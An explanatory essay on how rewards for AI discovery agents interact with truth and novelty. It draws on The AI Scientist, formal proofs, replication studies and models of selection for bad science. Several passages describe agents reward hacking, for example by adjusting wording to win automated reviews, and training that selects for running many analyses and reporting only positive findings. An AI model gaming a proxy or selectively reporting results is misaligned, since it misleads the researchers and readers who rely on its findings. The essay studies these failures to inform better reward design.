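# Rewarding AI research agents for findings that are both new and true

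## Discovery agents, their rewards, and when the truth about a finding arrives

A discovery agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it and reporting the result. Most current ones are built around a large language model, which writes and runs code, reads the output and picks the next step. Researchers have used these agents in machine learning, mathematics, chemistry and biomedicine, where they often produce results faster than anyone can check them. An agent's reward is whatever number or verdict decides which behaviour training reinforces, which result the agent keeps, or which work a journal publishes and a funder supports.

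People who build or fund AI research agents want findings that are both new and true. They usually have to score a finding long before anyone knows whether it is true, and for some findings nobody ever will. So they base the reward on something available at the time, such as a statistical test, a prediction of future citations or a reviewer's opinion. Human science has long done the same, with mixed results. Agents work faster than human scientists, and they can adapt to whatever the score favours.

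### A worked example: The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers in Britain and Canada. Its first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), proposed ideas in machine learning, judged whether they were new, edited an existing codebase to run an experiment, wrote up the result as a paper and reviewed its own paper. It could produce hundreds of what its makers called "medium-quality papers" in a week. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removed the need for human-written code templates and added a tree search, in which the agent branches out from promising experiments and abandons the others.

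*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account and divides the work into four phases. The agent first builds an archive of research directions within a field that the user names. Each entry has a title, a reason for pursuing the idea and a plan for an experiment. The agent searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

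The agent then runs experiments. In the version without templates, it does this in four stages: a preliminary investigation, the tuning of settings, the main research plan, and ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. The best-performing result of one stage becomes the starting point of the next. After each experiment, the agent takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal.

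In the third phase, it fills in a conference paper template section by section from its notes and plots, and spends 20 rounds searching for papers to cite. A separate component, the Automated Reviewer, then grades the manuscript by generating five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Another model call, acting as a senior editor, combines the reviews into one decision to accept or reject. Human reviewers at a conference workshop also scored one manuscript from this pipeline above the acceptance threshold.

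### Where the reward enters

A reward can act on an agent during training. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The AI Scientist runs on existing language models, so other systems are clearer examples of this. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes systems that write formal mathematical proofs, where the result from a proof-checking program can guide both training and search.

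A reward also affects results when an agent uses it to choose among its own runs. The AI Scientist does this each time it carries the best result of one experimental stage into the next, and its first version used automated reviews to decide which ideas entered the archive that later ideas built on. This selection can affect the output as much as training does, even though it changes no weights. If ten runs are equally good and their scores carry random, normally distributed error, the agent reports the run with the highest score, which on average is about one and a half standard deviations above the true value.

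The remaining place where selection happens is outside the agent, at journals, conferences and funders. The workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist's manuscript accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, so acceptance by the workshop carries much less weight. Lu and colleagues had also picked the most promising outputs by hand at every stage before submitting three manuscripts.

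### Proxies and the basic statistics

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. For example, the Automated Reviewer's grade is a proxy for a paper's scientific quality. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without improving what it was meant to measure. An agent would be reward hacking if it learned that more confident wording earns better reviews and changed only the wording.

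The most common proxy for truth in empirical science is a statistical test. For example, suppose a bag holds 10,000 coins, of which 100 are biased and land heads 80% of the time. To find the biased coins, an agent tosses each coin ten times and reports it as biased if at least nine tosses come up heads.

The p-value of a result is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no effect. A fair coin tossed ten times has an 11 in 1,024 chance of landing heads nine or more times, so nine heads has a p-value of about 0.011. A false positive is a test result that supports a false hypothesis, such as a fair coin landing heads nine or more times when we are testing for bias. About 106 of the 9,900 fair coins will do this. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time reaches nine heads in only 38% of tests, so the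 test has a power of 38% and finds about 38 of the 100 biased coins.

The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, which in this bag is 1%. Because this is so low, only a quarter of the about 144 coins the agent reports are biased, even though each has a p-value of 0.011 or lower. A p-value of 0.011 does not mean that the claim has a 1.1% chance of being wrong.

Held-out data are data kept from the agent until its method or hypothesis is fixed. If someone had tossed every coin twenty times and shown the agent only the first ten tosses, the other ten would be held out. Applying the same rule to the held-out tosses of the 144 reported coins would leave about 14 biased coins and one fair one. This shorter list would be much more reliable, but it would leave out most of the biased coins on the first list.

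Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer against the real decisions of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Some of the test papers dated from 2025, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the decisions. Among these papers, it accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected (its false-positive rate) and rejected 17% of those that the conference had accepted (its miss rate). Human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment had a false-positive rate of 17% and a miss rate of 52%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, is 66% in both cases, and on that basis Lu and colleagues call the two comparable.

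When a reviewer's decisions are used as a reward, it matters a lot whether its errors are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. If only one submission in ten deserved acceptance, a reviewer with the machine's error rates would be wrong in about 85% of its acceptances. Lu and colleagues also use the conference's decisions as "ground truth", a term that should mean the facts a finding could in principle be checked against. Acceptance decisions are only a proxy for those facts. A model that predicted them perfectly would have learned what reviewers like, but we still wouldn't know whether the findings held up.

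### When ground truth arrives

How much damage a proxy can do depends on how soon the facts correct it. Findings differ enormously in this respect.

| Ground truth arrives | Example | Cost of a check | Delay | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | A factored number; a computer-checked proof | Computing time | Seconds to about a day | Almost none, if the formal statement is the intended one |
| Late | A drug candidate; a new material | Laboratory work, then often trials | Days to years | Each test is only partly informative and can err in both directions |
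| Never, or only indirectly | A causal claim from one observational dataset | Low for repeating the analysis; high or prohibitive for a deciding experiment | No date | Bias that more data of the same kind do not remove |

A factored number is the simplest example of a result that can be checked immediately. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. Formal proof makes immediate checks possible in nearly all of mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes out every logical step in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows.

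The most striking example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct one day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

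They had confirmed four things. First, the formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it beforehand. Second, the code compiles, as dozens of people reported. Third, the code proves exactly that statement, which two independent comparison tools confirmed. Fourth, the underlying proof passes several checkers written by different programmers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

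None of this took much computing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. The fastest checker needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped university department has.

Explaining the proof took longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on 21 November that his own machine checks had finished without errors. The next day, his draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that he had not yet proved in classical terms. A reward based on whether the kernel accepted the proof would have given full credit at that point, even though the explanation was unfinished.

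Most of the noise left in a formal check comes from the statement being proved. Lean's kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement as written is false. An expert can spot this quickly, but the statement in the recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no one is known to have checked with care.

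Drug candidates and new materials are much harder to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a check costs almost nothing and can often be run as soon as the agent produces a candidate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A biomedical agent has to learn from feedback that the paper describes as "sparse, delayed, and noisy". A compound that kills tumour cells in a dish has passed one test, but finding out whether it helps patients takes years of trials, and those trials can also produce false positives or miss real effects. The designer therefore faces an awkward choice between rewarding the agent for the quick test result, which is a proxy, and waiting for the trials.

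Even a physical experiment may not settle a claim straight away. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Ding and colleagues recount that later scrutiny cast doubt on how the laboratory had identified its products. The robots had certainly made something, but it was unclear whether the measurements showed what the report claimed.

For some claims, no check is coming. In a set of health records, for example, people who take a vitamin might have heart attacks at a rate of 5%, and people who do not take it at a rate of 10%. The vitamin may halve the risk, or it may do nothing and the people who take it may be those who exercise, whose risk would have been 5% anyway. If the records contain nothing about exercise, both explanations predict the same table. A million more records from the same source would give more precise estimates of the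 two rates but would not help decide between the explanations. A randomised trial could help, but it would involve other people at another time, so it would bear on the original claim only indirectly. For many questions, such a trial would be unethical or impossible. According to Ding and colleagues, agents that turn datasets into written analyses mostly grade their own work.

Machine learning research, the field The AI Scientist works in, falls between the first two classes. Anyone with the code can rerun an experiment within hours or days to see whether it reproduces the reported number. The broader claim that a method works better in general takes longer to check because it requires tests on new data and new models. Often even the quick check isn't possible. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the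 random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Their sample is small and they call the rates directional, but the gap is wide enough that I would be surprised if it vanished in a larger sample.

### A mixed case: 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 open mathematics problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, credited the results to an internal model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that it described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They estimated very roughly that the computing for an average result cost $100 to $1,000.

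One model wrote all the manuscripts, but some could be checked faster than others. By Xena's count, about 45% came with some Lean code. The rest were ordinary written proofs, which readers have to check. In February, OpenAI wrote of an earlier batch of proofs that correctness in such specialised work "is hard to establish without expert review" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 papers that had needed repairs within four days of the release, and they regard such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

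Lean code did not always mean that a result had been checked, either. Of 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In mid-November, nobody had yet compared many of the remaining formal statements with the written ones, though Xena gave no reason to expect failures.

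Rewarding every manuscript in this collection on the day of release would have meant rewarding three wrong papers. Rewarding only complete Lean proofs would have avoided this, but it would also have given no reward for more than half of the collection, much of which may well be correct. Over time, such a rule would push an agent towards problems that are easy to state in Lean, which are not necessarily the ones mathematicians most want solved. There was no quick way to check the importance of the results. Leech and colleagues reported that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models had drawn up that ranking.

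### The design problem

For a given claim, let *T* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let *N* be a number between 0 and 1 for how much the claim adds to what people already knew. *N* has to measure more than whether the claim is unpublished, because a correct sum of two random forty-digit numbers is almost certainly unpublished but deserves no reward. The ideal reward is proportional to *T* × *N*, so a textbook fact (*N* = 0) and a new but false claim (*T* = 0) both earn nothing. Adding *T* and *N* instead would reward an agent for claims that are only true or only new.

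At the time of payment the designer normally observes neither *T* nor *N*. A formal proof is the exception for *T*, and even there the kernel is silent on whether somebody proved the theorem decades ago. What the designer does have is a signal *S*: the manuscript, the p-value, the review scores, perhaps a record of the runs. The best available payment is then the expected value of the product given the signal,

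reward = *k* × E[*T* × *N* | *S*],

where *k* sets the scale.

Scoring truth and novelty separately and multiplying the averages gives the wrong payment, because surprising claims are less often true. Suppose that half of an agent's claims are true but already known, half are new but false, and the signal cannot distinguish them. *T* and *N* then each average one half, so multiplying the averages gives a payment of a quarter of *k* per claim. The correct payment is zero, because none of the claims is both new and true.

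The harder problem is that the agent influences *S*. A designer might learn from past papers that four in five claims with a favourable review turn out to be true and new, and set the payment accordingly. But those papers were not written to please this particular reviewer. Once agents train against the review, or generate a hundred manuscripts and submit the one that scores best, favourable reviews become more common and a smaller share of them may mark real discoveries, while the payment for each stays the same. The designer would notice the error at the next multiplication if the finding were a factored number, but noticing might take years with a drug candidate, and with the vitamin records a result that reveals the error may never arrive.

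## Why paying for new and positive findings produces false ones

Imagine two discovery agents with the same abilities. One earns a fixed sum for every true statement it submits, on any subject. It will soon submit multiplication results, or report that tall people tend to weigh more than short ones, because such claims take almost no effort and never turn out wrong. The other agent earns the same sum for every statement that nobody has made before. It can pick columns of a database at random and report that accountants born in March own more umbrellas, which is new but which nobody has a reason to believe.

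Science mostly rewards new claims with positive results, meaning that a test supported the hypothesis. The demand for novelty excludes claims that are already known, and the test is meant to exclude false ones. But the test excludes fewer false claims than many people expect, and it becomes less reliable as claims get bolder and researchers make more attempts.

### The share of positive findings that are true

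Let *b* be the base rate, *W* the power of the test and *α* its false-positive rate. A fraction *bW* of all tested hypotheses are true and come out positive. A fraction (1 − *b*)*α* are false and come out positive anyway. So

share of positive findings that are true = *bW* / (*bW* + (1 − *b*)*α*).

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) used this calculation to argue that in many fields most claimed findings are wrong. He works with odds instead of shares. If there are *R* true hypotheses for every false one, a positive finding is more likely true than false only when *W* × *R* is larger than *α*.

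Conventional targets for a statistical test are 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If researchers run such a test on 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, they can expect 80 true positives and 45 false positives from the other 900, so 64% of the positive findings are true. If they choose bolder hypotheses, and only 10 of the 1,000 are true, they can expect 8 true positives and about 50 false ones. Only 14% of the positive findings are then true, even though the test is equally strict and nobody has made a mistake.

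The agent could also run 20 independent analyses of each hypothesis and report any positive result. The probability that all 20 analyses of a false hypothesis come out negative is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the effective false-positive rate would be 64%. A true hypothesis is almost certain to come out positive at least once. Ioannidis derives the same formula for independent teams studying one question when people hear only about the team that succeeded.

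| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Analyses of each | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 577 | 15% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 635 | 1.6% |

Twenty analyses of one dataset are never fully independent, so the actual damage falls between the one-analysis and twenty-analysis rows. In the worst case, a positive result raises the probability of a bold claim from 1% to 1.6%, a change hardly worth reporting.

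Repeated analysis also changes which hypotheses are worth testing. If every positive finding earns the same payment and the agent analyzes each hypothesis once, it earns 125 payments from the safer set and about 58 from the bolder one, so a bold finding would have to pay more than twice as much to attract the agent. With 20 analyses of each hypothesis, the agent earns 677 and 645 payments respectively, so a 5% premium is enough.

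Ioannidis's example of a low base rate is a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study has 60% power, a result that just reaches significance raises a variant's chance of being one of the ten from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If biased analysis or reporting turned a tenth of the would-be negative results into positive ones, the chance would rise only to 4.4 in 10,000.

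The formula is simple arithmetic, and critics have mostly attacked the inputs Ioannidis chose. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. They objected that his model gives even good studies so little weight as evidence that the "proof" becomes partly circular. Ioannidis replied (2007) that the share of true findings in his examples ranges from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the type of study, and that the equations work with any significance level. The model also sorts hypotheses into true and false, a limitation that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses. Real effects come in all sizes, and a drug that lowers blood pressure by a trivial amount fits neither category well. The formula is therefore better for showing how the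 share of true findings changes with the inputs than for estimating that share for a whole science.

### Four premises

The argument that rewards for new, positive findings produce false ones needs four premises:

1. The reward goes to findings that are new and positive.
2. Newer claims are less likely to be true before anyone tests them.
3. Another attempt costs little compared with the reward.
4. Nobody checks most claims, before or after the reward.

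If all four conditions hold, the most rewarded strategy is to test bold hypotheses many times and report the successes. The bottom row of the table shows the result. Each condition holds only in some places.

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton described what people now call the priority rule, under which whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and later discoverers get little or none. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave a rationale for it in 1994. A funder can't easily observe how hard a scientist works but can see a result, and a second discovery of the same fact adds little to what society knows. The rule also gives scientists a reason to publish quickly. The weakness in this rationale is that it assumes the first discoverer was right. Under the rule, a replication counts as a second discovery and gets little credit, even though it may provide most of the reason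 to believe the first.

Journals also prefer positive results. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, report that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* for years refused to publish failed replications of studies it had printed. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) examined every claim in a subsample of 200 papers and estimated that 2,747 of 3,066, or 89.6%, were statistically significant. If every hypothesis in those papers had been true and every test had 80% power, only 80% of the results would have been significant. Some nonsignificant results must have gone unreported, unless the tests were much more powerful than is usual in these fields.

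Designers can build agents that report negative results too. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for machine learning research that turns a clear negative result into a paper instead of discarding it. The system's first public deployment produced 166 papers, and the team kept the weak and failed ones for inspection.

The premise that newer claims are less probable does not always hold. A new prediction from a well-tested theory, for example, may be very likely. The premise is safer for claims that surprise experts, because those claims contradict what earlier evidence suggested. In the large psychology replication project described below, studies with more surprising results were less likely to replicate, but the correlation was only about −0.24.

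Asking agents for novel ideas doesn't necessarily make them bold. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had five agent frameworks and five language models generate 219,655 research ideas from sets of five published papers. The instructions all asked for novelty, but the ideas were closer in meaning to the starting papers than later human work citing those papers was, with an average distance of 0.32 compared with 0.41. Current agents may therefore be testing fairly safe hypotheses, though a training reward for novelty could push them further than these requests did.

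Extra attempts are cheapest where the experiment is a computation. Lu and colleagues put the cost of a paper from the template-based AI Scientist at $10 to $15. More ambitious systems cost more. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports an average of $3,765 and two to three days per paper. Re-analysing existing data costs very little. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and told both to use defensible methods. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents produced the evidence they were asked for. Their numbers conflict less than their conclusions, because the small effect that one agent reported lies inside the other's margin of error, but a reward for headline findings would depend on the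 conclusions. The premise that extra attempts are cheap is much weaker in a wet laboratory, where every attempt uses up reagents and weeks of work.

Checking is scarce almost everywhere outside formal mathematics. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated. A project in cancer biology set out to replicate 193 experiments and found public data for only four of them and a sufficiently detailed description of none. According to *The second half of harness design* (2026), each replicated paper cost $52,574 and took 197 weeks on average. The same money would pay for about 3,500 papers from the template-based AI Scientist, or 14 from *ScientistTwo*. The comparison is crude, since the replications involved living cells and the AI systems use only computers, but it suggests how far the number of claims produced could exceed the number checked.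 This argument doesn't apply to proofs written in Lean, because checking them is not scarce.

### What happened when people checked

Human scientists have long been rewarded for new and positive findings, and several large projects have tested whether the findings they publish replicate. The best known is the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), whose 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 volumes of three psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could, showed their plans to the original researchers and committed to an analysis in advance.

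Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and correctly measured, about 89 of the replications should have reached significance. Only 35 did, or 36%. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications. Studies with stronger original evidence replicated more often, at 63% for those with a p-value below 0.001 and 18% for those above 0.04. Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did.

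We can use the formula to roughly interpret the 36% replication rate. If the replications had the 92% power that the project calculated, about 37% of the original findings were true. If the original tests were honest and had 80% power, that would mean fewer than 4% of the hypotheses tested were true. But a base rate of 10% and an effective false-positive rate of 15% would also make about 37% of the findings true. So we can't tell from the replication rate alone whether psychologists tested unlikely ideas or tested ordinary ideas too loosely. The 37% estimate is also probably too low, because the project calculated power from the original effect sizes, which were often inflated, and a replication can easily miss an effect that is real but smaller.

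Later projects have produced similar numbers. SCORE, a much larger programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). One of its teams tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% when each paper counts once. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The cancer biology team completed 50 of its experiments, and The New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of the results held up.

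A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The new study may have differed in some way that mattered, or missed a real effect by chance. Some decline in effect sizes was also inevitable, because all of these projects selected mainly or only positive results, and effects selected that way tend to be smaller when repeated. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. SCORE's team applied 13 definitions to the same replications and got rates from 29% to 75%. Still, the effects shrank in every one of these fields, as the formula predicts when journals select for positive results.

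### Selection without cheating

One explanation for these numbers is that scientists respond to incentives by cutting corners. Smaldino and McElreath showed that the same outcome can arise when nobody responds to incentives at all. In their computer model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each laboratory has a fixed level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which stands for the rigour of its methods. Effort lowers the false-positive rate,

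*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*),

but takes time, so the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. All laboratories begin with 80% power and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a new study in about 63% of rounds. Journals accept every positive new result and no negative one.

After each round, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another ten randomly chosen laboratories then founds a new one, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes. No laboratory cheats or changes its methods on purpose.

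Under the equations, a laboratory at the starting level of effort publishes about 0.08 positive findings per round, of which 64% are true (top row of the table). A laboratory at minimum effort has a false-positive rate of 67%, starts a study every round and publishes 0.68 positive findings per round, of which 12% are true. It publishes almost nine times as much, so it leaves far more descendants. In the simulations, average effort fell towards the minimum, and false discoveries came to dominate the literature.

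Smaldino and McElreath then tested replication as a remedy. They made every replication publishable and penalized a laboratory by 100 times the value of a publication whenever another laboratory failed to replicate its finding. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Among many careless laboratories, a few escape detection by luck, and those few outperform every careful laboratory and produce the next generation of laboratories.

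*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the original program that had kept the laboratories' actual replication rate from evolving. In the corrected version, replications briefly made up almost all research because they were guaranteed publication, and laboratories put less and less effort into them. New but careless work then became more advantageous, and the original conclusion still held.

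*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) poses a more serious challenge. In its model, laboratories can spend effort on choosing hypotheses as well as on testing them, so a careful laboratory can raise its base rate from 1% towards 25%. High effort can then survive without any replication. But giving every laboratory the 25% base rate without effort leads back to bad science. Careful selection helps a laboratory only while tests are strict, because then a better hypothesis is more likely to come out positive. Once tests are so loose that nearly everything comes out positive, as in the bottom two rows of the table, a laboratory gains nothing from choosing well. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, and a field's starting point determines which one it reaches.

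Evidence from real laboratories fits the pessimistic outcome in at least one respect. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over the period despite repeated calls for larger samples. They concede that such data can't show that selection kept power low, since ignorance or lack of money could also keep samples small. They also stress that many scientists do careful work and that publication counts are rarely all that matters in a career.

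### Training as the same process

Selection needs variation, consequences and inheritance. In science, these depend on hiring committees and doctoral students, and selection takes decades. Developers supply all three directly when they train an agent. The agent's attempts vary, the reward scores them, and the updated model inherits whatever scored well.

A simple form of training can quickly teach an agent to search through many analyses for a positive finding. Suppose that a developer has an agent test many hypotheses, keeps only the runs with a positive finding and trains the next version to imitate them. At first, the agent tests each hypothesis once in 99% of its runs and searches through 20 analyses in the other 1%. If 10% of the hypotheses are true, a single test gives a positive finding 12.5% of the time and a search gives one 68% of the time, so searches make up a larger share of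 the runs that the developer keeps. If each new version copies the mix it was trained on, searches make up 5% of runs after one round, 23% after two, 62% after three and 90% after four. The agent doesn't need to be told to search or to have any notion of deceiving anyone.

This example leaves out other influences on the agent. A language model already has habits from earlier training when such training begins, and those habits can be good. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial coding agents 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Telling the agents to take an anti-immigration researcher's point of view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, whereas human researchers with such views had produced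 shifted estimates. Explicitly telling the agents to look for supporting results raised the share of one agent's runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, even though the estimates in those runs barely changed.

The experiment used an instruction in a prompt, not a training reward, so it doesn't show what training would do. It does suggest that an agent can keep its good habits when given a hint but abandon them when directly asked for positive findings. Rewarding only positive findings amounts to making that request in every training run.

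### Where agents differ from human scientists

Agents face the same incentives as human researchers but can run more analyses with less effort. A human team that wants 20 analyses has to spend hours on them, and the tedium alone probably prevents some selective analysis. In the immigration study, human teams ran about 16 statistical models each, while one agent ran about 18 and the other 53. Running more models becomes a problem when a paper reports only one of them, but Alizadeh and colleagues had all the models on record and could see the whole spread of results.

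Reputation restrains human scientists but not AI agents. A scientist whose findings keep failing to replicate may lose grants, colleagues and students. An agent has no career, and a later failure affects it only if a designer feeds that failure back into the reward. A replication that takes 197 weeks will often arrive after the developer has replaced the model that made the claim. The developer has a reputation too, but one company may be responsible for thousands of findings published under many users' names, and outsiders may not know which model produced each one.

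Copies of one model can also share mistakes. If two independent reviewers each accept a given false claim 5% of the time, both will accept it only once in 400 cases. If the reviewers are copies that make the same mistakes, both may accept it once in 20 cases, and the second review then catches nothing the first missed.

How much agents have in common is unclear. Tang and Yang found that agents' ideas within a research area were 7.5% less spread out than human papers, and switching to another language model increased the spread only a little. Alizadeh and colleagues found no such narrowing in methods. One agent was about as varied as the human teams, and the other produced nearly three times as many models as the first. But when the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both departed from the human teams in the same direction, apparently because they tended to choose the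 same questions. Agents that vary in most choices can therefore still share an error in one, and their agreement would hide it.

### Self-correction

Replication is a powerful filter, so one reply to all this is that science corrects itself and a few false findings do no lasting harm. If the bold claims on the list that was 14% true are tested once more, with the same power and false-positive rate, about 6 of the 8 true claims and 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones survive, and the new list is 72% true. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) made this argument in response to Ioannidis.

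They also cite a survey that shows the limits of relying on replication. Of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases, researchers had studied 166 three or more times, and only six of those replicated consistently. Self-correction worked for the 166, but the other 434 had been studied less. Replication is also a weaker filter when findings come from repeated analysis. One replication raises the share of true findings in the earlier list from 1.6% to only 20%.

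Correction also comes too late to affect the reward. The papers in SCORE's sample appeared between 2009 and 2018, and the replication results appeared in April 2026. By then, many of the original researchers had presumably been promoted for that work, and their students had learned its methods. An agent would have gone through many rounds of training in that time. Correcting the literature helps readers know what to believe, but it doesn't undo the selection of the methods that produced the errors.

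### False positives as the price of exploration

The other reply is that false positives are an acceptable result of ambitious research. The Open Science Collaboration writes, "A healthy discipline will have many false starts". *How can we make sound replication decisions* (2025) describes two stronger versions of this view. Daniele Fanelli considers talk of a crisis unwarranted, because nobody should expect every study in a working field to replicate. Richard Shiffrin and colleagues argue that science may need a lot of non-replicable work, possibly close to the present amount, to progress at its best.

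This is a convincing defence of bold hypotheses. If every finding in a field replicated, its researchers would probably be testing things they already knew. Moving from the safer set of 1,000 hypotheses to the bolder one reduces the true findings from 80 to 8, but the move may still be justified if each bold discovery is worth more than ten times as much as a safe one.

The same defence doesn't cover repeated analysis with selective reporting. In the bold set, going from 1 analysis to 20 adds 2 true findings and about 586 false ones. The agent explores no new hypotheses and makes the true findings harder to pick out, yet its reward for positive findings is 11 times as large.

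Whether false positives are acceptable also depends on what it costs to identify them. If each hypothesis is tested once, someone would have to replicate an average of 1.6 claims to find each true one in the safer set and about 7 in the bolder set. If each bold hypothesis is analyzed 20 times, that rises to 65. At the cancer biology project's cost per paper, replication would cost roughly $82,000, $380,000 and $3.4 million per true finding, respectively. Conjectures of which only 1.6% are true would be well worth checking in a field where a computer can check each one in minutes. For claims like the one about vitamins and heart attacks, spending more on replications with similar data would not help.

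## Measuring novelty: difference from prior work, surprise and predicted citations

The ideal reward multiplies truth by *N*, the amount a claim adds to what people already knew. Nobody can measure *N* directly from a manuscript, so designers score something else and call it novelty. This can be how much the claim differs from everything already written, how unexpected it is given what some observer believes, or how much it influences later work.

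Difference from prior work, surprise and influence often go together, but each can also appear alone. A count of the vowels in the titles of all chemistry papers from 1987 would differ from everything in print, but it would surprise nobody and influence nothing, and a miscount would be just as different. Most people are surprised to learn that a group of 23 has a better than even chance of containing two people with the same birthday, but that fact has been in textbooks for decades, and another paper announcing it would have no influence. Surprising claims can also be false. In 2011 physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and later traced the result mainly to a loose cable. A review article can influence a field for years without making one new or unexpected claim, and false findings can be influential too, as the evidence on citations below suggests.

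### Difference from prior work

Many research agents check their ideas against the literature. Typically, a language model turns the idea into search queries, sends them to a database such as Semantic Scholar and keeps the closest papers. A model judge then compares the idea with each paper and rejects the idea if any paper is too similar. This check catches an unoriginal idea only if the search finds the earlier paper and the judge recognises the resemblance.

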